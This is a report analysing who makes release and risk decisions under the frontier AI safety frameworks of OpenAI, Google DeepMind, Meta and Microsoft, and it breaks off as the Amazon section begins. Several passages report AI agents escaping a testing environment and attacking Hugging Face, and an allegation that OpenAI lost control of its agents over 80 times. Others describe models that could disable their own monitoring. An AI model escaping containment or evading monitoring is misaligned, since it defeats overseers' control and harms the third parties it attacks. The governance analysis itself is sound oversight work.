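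The newer document uses numbered tiers in place of High and Critical. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older thresholds almost word for word, so a finding under one document should usually apply under the other. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This makes it easier for the people making the finding to err on the safe side, since they don't have to prove that a danger exists.

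Section 6, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian act in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code in the EU, where its board of directors oversees risk. The section does not name a person or an executive office. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

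A regulator can use this arrangement to identify which company to contact, but it is much less useful for finding out who made a decision. Elsewhere, the Frontier Governance Framework states that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, without specifying who gives the approval. The framework therefore does not assign the release decision to anyone. The chief executive's role is set out only in the other document.

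Section 6 assigns only one of the four roles in the Code of Practice, oversight. The public version of OpenAI's EU framework is only a summary, so the full version may include the names of the executives who hold the other three.

The head of preparedness appears once, in the section on amendments, as one of those who may propose updates. This is the only power that OpenAI's published frameworks give the head of preparedness by title. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership may also propose updates. OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight".

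### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams and put separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks.

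An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publication. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

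In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a Preparedness team, which depends partly on what counts as a team. OpenAI has not published an organisation chart that would settle the question. The Next Web reported that Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The spokesperson's statement did not name a new head of preparedness.

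The Next Web overstated the Preparedness team's role when it argued that, under the old structure, "a named team owned that call", meaning the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold. Even in the beta, the team supplied the evidence, the SAG assessed it, and the chief executive made the final decision. By April 2025 the decision rules no longer mentioned the team, so OpenAI could reorganise its testers in 2026 without changing Appendix B.

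The reorganisation may still affect how good those decisions are. A single team can notice when two moderate dangers add up to a serious one. The Preparedness Framework gives an example: a model that is good at hacking and can pursue long plans without human direction might disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to detect every other risk. The attack on Hugging Face involved much the same combination. If the cyber specialists and the self-improvement specialists write separate reports, somebody has to combine their findings. Jain or the SAG could do that, but the SAG reviews evidence gathered by others, so it can easily miss risks nobody has looked for.

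Decentralisation also has an advantage, because specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier than a central office that receives finished reports. The Next Web acknowledged this and pointed out that many security organisations have decentralised for the same reason. Whether it works at OpenAI probably depends on how free those specialists are to report bad news about a product that their colleagues want to launch.

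Jain is now the named executive responsible for the people who assess catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports. She seems the most likely current holder of the role called "safety organization leader" in Appendix B. The statement did not give her a veto over releases or specify whether she sits on the SAG.

She took charge of this work during heavy turnover. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; the head of ethics; and the chief futurist. Some of them may have belonged to the SAG, which consists of OpenAI leaders. But the framework does not name the SAG's members or chair, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much of the group changed that summer.

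### Has OpenAI changed its rules since then?

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already revising the Preparedness Framework when the dispute broke out. The company had a reason to hurry, because it had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

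Appendix B was probably still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, to its model GPT-6 Astra. Where the post mentions the Preparedness Framework, it links to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version. That announcement says that the SAG reviews the safeguards and the leadership makes the final decision. There is no public sign of a later version with different decision rules.

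OpenAI has been more active on the rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The framework will have to give someone who reads the documents the authority to reject them if they are to stop a training run.

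By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. This could be a significant extension, because OpenAI would review a dangerous model before its own employees began to use it. In the same post, the company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

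The post is vague about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In the 2025 framework, the SAG regularly reviewed covered deployments, so "may" looks like a weaker commitment. But the new post also covers early decisions about training and internal use, many of which never went to the SAG, and OpenAI may simply have wanted one phrase for all of them. A blog post is also weak evidence that the company has repealed part of its framework.

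Outsiders can now see more of OpenAI's testing, but their access is limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the arrangement fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. The lack of access to internal messages also limits oversight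 of OpenAI's decisions, because those messages would be one of the few places to learn whether the chief executive had overruled the SAG.

California sued OpenAI on the same day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

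No court has ruled on these claims. The state has sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred placeholders for defendants it has not yet identified, but it has not named any executive. It also has not named OpenAI OpCo LLC, the entity that section 6 makes responsible for California's frontier AI act, perhaps because it is relying on older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. If the case reaches discovery, the state could request the SAG's written recommendations and the leadership's responses, which would show how often the chief executive has followed the SAG's advice.

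## Who decides at Google DeepMind?

A committee at Google DeepMind called the Launch Review forum approves the release of Google's AI models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). Google does not identify the forum's chair or members in its description of the forum.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't mention the forum. In the current version, "the appropriate governance function" must approve a model that has reached a capability threshold, but the company does not explain what that function is. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Google belongs to Alphabet, so the function could be at any of several corporate levels.

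The framework has had four versions. Only the second, from February 2025, contains the names of any councils.

| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Threshold determination | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Approval of the response plan | Unassigned | Governance bodies "such as" three councils | Unassigned | Unassigned |
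| Release decision for a model that has reached a threshold | Unassigned | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0 |
| Oversight of how staff apply the framework | Unassigned | AGI Safety Council | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" | As in 3.0 |

### Version 1.0: "we" will make a plan

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for capability thresholds. Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels, and aimed to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning.

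Google DeepMind said "we" would write a response plan if a model triggered an alert. If the safeguards were not ready, "we" would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. The stricter safeguard levels required proof before release that the protections worked, but the company did not assign anyone to judge that proof.

Version 1.0 had no section on governance. In its list of future work, the company wrote that it was still exploring which bodies to alert when a model reached an evaluation threshold. This item is under a heading about outside authorities and experts, so it may not have concerned internal committees.

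The gap mattered less when the framework was announced. Google DeepMind (2024) called it exploratory, said the risks were beyond the capabilities of existing models, and expected to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

### Version 2.0: three councils, "and/or"

The second version came out on 4 February 2025 with a short governance section. Google DeepMind (2025) required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan whenever a Google model reached an alert threshold. Its examples were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work.

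The rule required approval, but not from any particular one of the three councils. Its wording, "such as", makes them examples, and "and/or" means that one could be enough. Google DeepMind could have complied by sending a plan to the Responsibility and Safety Council without ever showing it to the AGI Safety Council, or by using a fourth body unknown to the public.

Only one sentence assigned a definite task to a particular council. The AGI Safety Council would "periodically review the implementation of the Framework", a form of oversight, but the sentence did not give it the power to correct any problems it found.

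Under a separate clause, once a model had reached a Critical Capability Level, the company would make it generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The clause didn't mention the three councils, though they are the obvious candidates.

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report*, also from February 2025, gives a different account of launches. "Executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI assessed the test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision", whereas the other document from that month described governance bodies approving plans. The executives may have sat on the councils, but Google did not say so.

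### Who sits on these bodies?

Google has described five bodies that could have some part in a decision about catastrophic risk.

| Body | Level | What it does, according to Google or Google DeepMind | Publicly identified leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Could approve response plans under version 2.0; reviewed how staff applied the framework | Shane Legg, co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist |
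| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Could approve response plans under version 2.0; evaluates projects and advises teams | Lila Ibrahim, Chief Operating Officer, and Helen King, Vice President for Responsibility |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 | None given |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases | None given |
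| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term effects of AGI | None given |

Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists the three leaders but not the other members of either council. Google says the AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, but doesn't name them in its description of the council.

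The website also describes a weaker role for the Responsibility and Safety Council than version 2.0 did. The council "evaluates" research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, a general statement of how the company intends to develop AI, and works with teams by "advising and partnering". This wording describes a body that makes recommendations. The AGI Safety Council works with it to protect the company's "processes, systems and research" against extreme risks, which could mean that the AGI Safety Council can refuse a launch or only that it meets regularly.

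Ibrahim helps run the organisation whose projects her council reviews, so under the EU's Code of Practice she would probably fit the ownership role better than the independent monitoring role. King's title is closer to monitoring. Having them co-chair the council may be a sensible way to give its reviews influence inside the company, but this would be easier to assess if Google DeepMind published what happens when the two disagree.

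### Version 3.0: a wider gate and no names

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). The company removed the names of all three councils and the requirement that someone approve a response plan. It also removed a passage under which a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until safeguards were ready.

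Version 3.0 required approval for more decisions than Version 2.0, although the public could no longer tell who had to give it. Version 2.0 had required approval before a dangerous model became generally available, so a limited release to selected customers might not have needed it. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to external deployments in general and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside Google.

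In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted its "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The framework sets out criteria for these determinations, such as how well the safeguards work and how widely the company will deploy the model, but it is much less explicit about who applies them.

Google DeepMind did not explain the removal in its list of past versions. It probably had not abolished the councils, because its website still described two of them in March 2026. It may have wanted to be able to reorganise its committees without reissuing the framework each time. Lawyers may also have preferred a phrase that would be harder to breach.

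### Version 3.1: a governance section without a governor

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) replaced version 3.0 on 17 April 2026. Its "Governance and Accountability" section is one paragraph long. The company says its governance structure is "well-established and comprehensive" and that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a case.

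All of this may be true inside Google, but the paragraph does not name a committee, an office or a person, so an employee with a concern could not use it to find out where an escalated case goes. The new glossary defines more than a dozen terms, including "safety case" and "alert threshold", but not "governance function".

The main change in version 3.1 was a new lower tier of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for risks of "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches one of these levels also needs the governance function's consent before external release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, particularly because of the new tier.

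Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework was still the latest on its *Frontier Safety* page at the end of July 2026. In October, the contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed assessments against both tiers. The *Frontier Safety* page does not list a separate framework for California or the European Union comparable to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and Google DeepMind's framework does not identify the legal entities that must comply.

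### From a test result to a release

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the biology test, adopted version 3.1 for its June launch. Its model is new, so the framework requires a full assessment before the first external release. If the model were an update, somebody would first have to judge whether its abilities had grown enough to need another assessment. The framework doesn't specify who makes that judgment, since its wording is only "we determine".

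Staff then run the early warning evaluations. This testing isn't assigned to anyone in particular either, although the company may bring in outside experts "as needed". Others could try to reproduce the numerical test result for biological weapons, but for thresholds that concern AI research, Google DeepMind may also rely on information about how much its own research has accelerated, which outsiders can't easily check.

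Suppose the ratio of 2.4 in Larkfield's test exceeds the alert threshold, which the company sets slightly below the Critical Capability Level. Someone must then decide how close the model is to the level itself, but **no one is assigned that decision**. The stated commitment is only that "we will assess the proximity". Larkfield's two biologists could conclude that the model enables severe harm, only significant harm, or neither. If they disagreed, they would have no numerical definition of "severe" or "significant" to settle the matter.

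If they decide that a model reaches neither tier, it "will be deemed" to pose an acceptable risk under the framework, and the governance function does not have to examine it. Google's Launch Review forum would presumably still review the release, but it would already have a finding that the model is not dangerous enough for the stricter process.

**No one is assigned to write or approve the response plan**, which is the next step. Most plans will consist of stronger safeguards. But if staff judge the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold", so someone could respond to an alert by making it less sensitive. There are good technical reasons to do this when a test turns out to be too easy. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the plan, but that requirement has since been removed.

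Larkfield's staff now build the safeguards and assess the residual risk. **No specific author is assigned to that assessment.** If the model has reached the critical level, they must add a safety case. They may consider how well the filter works, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether a competitor already offers the same ability with weaker protections. Google DeepMind treats the competitor's model as one factor among several and does not require the extra approval that Anthropic requires when a decision relies heavily on an argument about competitors.

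The framework mentions someone other than "we" only for the release decision. The launch may go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable, so **a decision-maker exists but is not publicly identified**. Larkfield's product team would still break the framework if it launched without that finding. The chief executive could not approve the general launch on her own authority either, unless she were the appropriate governance function, which the text does not rule out.

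Security has a separate test, which is less specific about who decides. The company must either reach the recommended level of protection for the model's weights or "otherwise assess" that its protection is adequate. It may also conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. No one is assigned to make either judgment, even though publishing weights is the one release that a company can't take back.

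When the outside researcher gets past Larkfield's filter on 22 June, staff may revise the safety case, and any material revision goes to the governance function "for review". **Nobody has a stated power to withdraw the model.**

### Who picks the appropriate function?

There is a practical case for leaving the approver unspecified. Google releases many models, from small ones that run on a phone to its largest Gemini systems, and a single council would not suit all of them. Version 3.1 also lets the governance function approve low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment, and a senior council would not want to meet for each one.

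Someone must choose which body is "appropriate", and the framework does not specify who. An executive who wants a launch could send the case to the reviewers most likely to agree. Outsiders could not object that the wrong body had approved the model, since they would not know which body was the right one. Google DeepMind could solve most of this problem by adding a sentence that assigns models at the critical level to a particular council and leaves the choice flexible for other models.

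The Launch Review forum is probably the function the framework refers to, or one of them. Google published a description of the forum two months before version 3.1, and the forum approves model releases, as the framework's function must. If they are the same, a collective body makes the release decision, though the framework's wording alone does not assign that decision to anyone.

### Does any individual have a vote?

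No version of the framework gives an individual a decision right. The chief executive, Demis Hassabis, presumably has great influence over what Google DeepMind releases, but the framework does not mention his position. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both give the chief executive a decision right.

Legg's authority is easy to overestimate because he is a co-founder and leads the council whose name sounds most relevant to catastrophic risk. In 2025 that council could approve a response plan if someone sent it one, but no published rule let him personally block the plan. From version 3.0 onward, the framework does not mention the council.

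Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Tom Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and "head of governance" when version 2.0 of the framework came out, but the framework does not connect that title to the governance function. Public announcements do not show who made a decision either. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, but he could have done so whether he made the decision or only wrote the blog post.

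### Google DeepMind or Google?

The best evidence suggests that Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, because the Launch Review forum belongs to it. Google says that its many applications go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. Google DeepMind could therefore approve a Gemini model while reviewers elsewhere in Google delay the search feature that uses it. Google has not published a rule for the harder case, in which it wants a model that the Launch Review forum has refused.

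As the parent organisation, Google can presumably overrule Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 included the Google Trust & Compliance Council among its examples of approving bodies, which suggested a role for the parent, but the list used "and/or", so Google DeepMind's own councils could have approved a plan without it. Version 3.1 mentions escalation but does not specify whether the last step is at Google DeepMind, Google or Alphabet.

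The framework gives Alphabet's directors no stated power over a release, whereas OpenAI's board can reverse one. Alphabet's directors also don't have to approve changes to the framework, while Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes. Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" review the annual assessment and any new version of the framework.

Some of the directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but the council only makes recommendations, and it deals with the long-term future of AGI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord, but the council would be poorly suited to serve as the independent board committee in that accord because it includes the managers whose work such a committee would have to check.

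## Who decides at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon?

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves the deployment of the company's most advanced models. Microsoft leaves the decision to unnamed "Executive Officers" or their delegates. Amazon's rules refer only to "senior leadership", but they list three recipients for reports that a model has exceeded a capability threshold.

All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, and each had published a frontier safety framework by February 2025. Meta has since rewritten its framework and assigned the main decisions to two specific offices. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 but did not change the wording of the clause on who decides. Amazon was still citing its original framework in November 2025.

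| | Meta, version 2 (2026) | Microsoft, February 2026 | Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Director of Alignment and Risk | Unassigned | An evaluation team |
| Threshold determination | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Review or recommendation before release | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A recommendation with no stated author | Unassigned |
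| Release decision | Chief AI Officer | Executive Officers or their delegates | Unassigned ("senior leadership") |
| Oversight | Internal governance function and board | Internal audit and board | Company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program |

### Meta in 2025: "a leadership team"

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's catastrophic scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and safeguards could not remove the risk. Meta promised to stop developing any model at this level. A model at the high level would significantly help an attacker without making the attack possible, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to the moderate level.

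Before a release, staff assessed the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams reviewed this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". Finally, "a leadership team" could ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the release.

The release clause does not identify the members of this team, and the word "a" leaves open whether the same team decided every time. In other clauses, "company leaders" took part in risk assessments, "senior decision-makers" took part in a central review process, and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. These may have been the same few people or several separate groups. Outsiders learned only that they were senior, so they could not tell who was responsible for the release decision.

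Meta was vaguest about who made the most serious finding. Senior-level decision-makers approved the decision on whether a model posed moderate or high risk. For the critical level, which would have stopped development, Meta wrote only that "we assign the model to the critical threshold".

### Meta in 2026: two offices

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document in 2026 and is officially its second version. It assigns most of the work to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. The director is responsible for assessing risks, writing the public reports on each model and updating the framework. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process and must give the director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job.

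Staff first test a version of the model without safeguards. Meta keeps some of these tests from the teams that train the model, so that they can't tune it to the questions. The Chief AI Officer and the director then assign the model to one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. That level determines which protections Meta must have before it can consider deploying the model.

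Once the safeguards are ready, staff assess the residual risk, and the same kinds of teams as in 2025 review it. Either the Chief AI Officer or the director then asks for more testing, requires better safeguards or approves the model, but a separate section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

Meta also changed what the levels mean. A model now counts as high if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which is a lower threshold than uniquely enabling one. The framework also covers loss of control, such as a model disabling the systems that monitor it. The two officers should therefore see more models rated high than under the old definitions.

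The consequences of a critical rating have become less strict, at least in tone. The label in Meta's table changed from "Stop development" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations" in 2026. Meta now allows a critical model's development to continue if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The two officers oversee access to the model's weights, but Meta writes "we will only continue development" without specifying who gives permission. Outsiders therefore can't tell who may keep training a dangerous model, although they can tell who may release one.

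Meta counts use by its own staff and trials on a small percentage of its users as types of deployment, so the Chief AI Officer's approval should extend to both, as well as to public launches. Before a trial with a more capable model, however, Meta requires only a preliminary assessment of the catastrophic risks. A modified model keeps its old rating if the change is "non-material", and Meta does not require any particular person to make that judgment.

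### What happens if the two officers disagree?

The framework uses "and" for the threshold determination and "or" for the release decision, which gives the director different powers at each stage.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the biology test, adopted Meta's rules. Its Chief AI Officer agrees with the biologist who played down the test result and wants to rate the model moderate. The director agrees with the other biologist and wants to rate it high. Both must assign the level, and the model can't go forward without one. Read literally, the rules let the director hold up the June launch by refusing the lower rating.

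The director has less power at the release stage. If the two officers agree on a high rating and the director then asks for a better filter, the Chief AI Officer could still approve the model, because the release clause requires only one of them to decide. The director could not do the same without the Chief AI Officer's consent, which the accountability section requires.

Meta may have intended the director to send models back for more work and the Chief AI Officer to give final approval. That would reconcile the two clauses, but Meta does not state it explicitly.

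The director also has less power over the rating than it appears, because the other person who must agree is the director's boss. Anthropic has a similar problem if its chief executive can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer, but at Meta the reporting line is explicit. A director who insisted on a high rating would need unusual independence or support from someone above the Chief AI Officer.

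Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has no stated role in these decisions. He could presumably overrule either officer. Meta's delay of one of its Muse models may be better evidence of who makes the final decision in practice.

### How much is left to the officers' judgment?

Meta has narrowed the officers' discretion in some areas by publishing numerical thresholds. Its cybersecurity tests begin with simple "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates the model's cyberattack abilities as moderate or lower.

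A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not deploy it until staff have run harder tests. It would keep that rating if, for example, it broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. The provisional rating is useful because it keeps an officer in a hurry from treating a model as safe just because the harder tests haven't been run.

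The framework gives numbers for the safeguards against biological weapons but not for the danger itself. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop such a weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks meant to bypass its safeguards.

Larkfield's filter stopped 94% of dangerous requests in trials, so it might well pass the ordinary part of a test like this. It is less reliable against deliberate attacks, as the outside researcher finds after the launch. The 40% minimum seems low for a risk of mass death, although Meta says it may raise the figure for more capable models. Meta also requires models above the moderate level to refuse consistently under the most advanced known attacks.

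The dispute over Larkfield's ratio of 2.4 would still go to the two officers. Meta compares biology results with thresholds such as expert performance "where possible", but it has not published a ratio at which help becomes substantial. It also reserves the right to consider factors outside the framework when making a final deployment decision.

### Who checks Meta's officers?

Meta's company-wide review of new launches checks that the required protections are in place. An internal governance function periodically examines how the company manages risk. The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance", a broad phrase that does not clearly include the power to reverse a release, which OpenAI's rules give its board.

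Meta is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. All reports will ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly will reach that same officer. Anthropic avoids this problem by including a director among the recipients of complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

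Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches in good faith, and its general whistleblower policy may give them another way to do so. A simple improvement would be to send complaints about either officer directly to the board.

### Microsoft: a final decision by officers or delegates

The governance section of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how a particular model gets approved. OpenAI's newer document has the same title, but its governance section assigns legal duties to companies.

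Microsoft first runs general tests of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test the model again. Microsoft will deploy it only once that rating has fallen to medium or low.

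Microsoft mostly does not specify in its framework who does this work, except that internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. It does not specify who assigns the ratings, even though a one-level difference can determine whether a model needs extra safeguards.

"Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft’s AI governance program (or their delegates)" receive the completed assessments and a recommendation. The recommendation must argue that the model's risk is low or medium after safeguards, that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation make it possible to deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates then make "the final decision" on whether to approve the recommendation.

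They therefore receive the evidence and decide what to do with it. They also have to judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities and reduce its risks. This duty is useful because an executive who approves a model can't simply blame the testers for a careless assessment. But good faith is a modest standard, since an honest team with too little time can still underestimate a model.

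Benefits have a more limited role here than in Anthropic's current policy. The recommendation has to include all three arguments, so a large benefit should not excuse a high residual risk.

The power to delegate makes the clause much weaker. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require the delegate to be independent of the team that built the model. An Executive Officer could pass the decision to the head of a product group, who would have an interest in the launch. Microsoft may well have internal rules against this, and a company of its size needs some delegation.

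Microsoft refers to "Officers" in the plural but doesn't explain whether they must all agree. If Larkfield had two such officers and only one accepted the existing filter, she might believe she had approved the launch while the other believed he had blocked it. The officers are best classified as a loosely defined collective body, because the wording describes a type of executive rather than a particular job and doesn't give any one officer a separate veto.

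### Which models reach Microsoft's executives?

The Executive Officers clearly decide on models that staff rated high or critical before adding safeguards. Their role in other cases is less certain. Microsoft's threshold tables allow a model rated low or medium to go ahead under the company's ordinary Responsible AI Program. The clause on the officers' decision makes no exception for these models, but it refers to assessments both before and after safeguards, which suggests Microsoft wrote it mainly for the more dangerous ones.

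The rating, which no one is assigned to make, can determine who makes the release decision. Under the biology thresholds, for example, a model is rated high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education who is trying to develop and deliver a known weapon. Larkfield's testers would have to decide whether a ratio of 2.4 was meaningful. If they said no, the model could go through the ordinary programme, and the Executive Officers might never see the disagreement between the two biologists.

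Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous abilities in 2026, but it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. Until it has those criteria, the officers will have to rely on their own judgment of what is acceptable, or on that of the staff who write the recommendation.

Microsoft also promises in the framework to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The promise is worded with "we", so no officer has an explicit duty to order the pause. The Executive Officers could prevent deployment by rejecting a recommendation, but it is less clear that further training would need their approval.

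### Who are the Executive Officers?

The framework does not give the Executive Officers' names or job titles. The term may have a fairly precise meaning, because American securities rules require listed companies to identify their executive officers. If Microsoft uses the term in that sense, the candidates are on a short public list. An outsider would still need to know which of them are responsible for AI governance and whether they delegated a particular decision.

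A 2024 Microsoft training page on responsible AI offers a possible answer. It describes the company's Senior Leadership Team as "the final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters, which would presumably include a model that could help build a biological weapon. But the page does not connect this team to the Executive Officers in the framework, and the team could be a higher authority that handles only exceptional cases.

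On the same page, Microsoft presents shared responsibility as a strength. It says it relies on a network of groups "rather than a single organization or individual leading this work". One of them, the Office of Responsible AI, defines the roles of the company's governing bodies. Microsoft therefore probably has an internal document that identifies who approves a frontier model, and it could publish that part without changing how the company operates.

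Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that verifies whether staff have addressed the risks. This is evidence that someone checks models before launch, but this description does not show who decides whether to launch them.

The one specific office the framework mentions is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews proposed changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. The framework does not give this officer the power to decide on releases, although the title might suggest it. The officer may be one of the Executive Officers or their delegate, but the title alone is not enough to tell.

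### What Microsoft changed in 2026

The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, already gave the final decision to the Executive Officers or their delegates. Microsoft now promises to discuss possible improvements at least every twelve months, instead of every six. It also has to publish material changes within 30 days of adopting them, whereas it previously promised to publish updates only "where appropriate".

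Microsoft says in its change log that the revision followed new rules in California, New York and the European Union. It now runs its first round of tests on every model those laws cover. According to Davis Polk's *California Governor Signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the California law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer's framework to address internal governance practices, among other subjects.

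When Microsoft revised its framework a month after the Californian law took effect, it kept "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" as its description of the decision-makers. The company evidently did not think the law required more detail, and the law gives that view some support because it places the duty on the developer as a whole.

### Amazon: who hears the bad news?

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets thresholds for three kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Staff test a model's full abilities and, if it reaches a threshold, test its safeguards. Amazon promises not to deploy the model publicly until the safeguards work.

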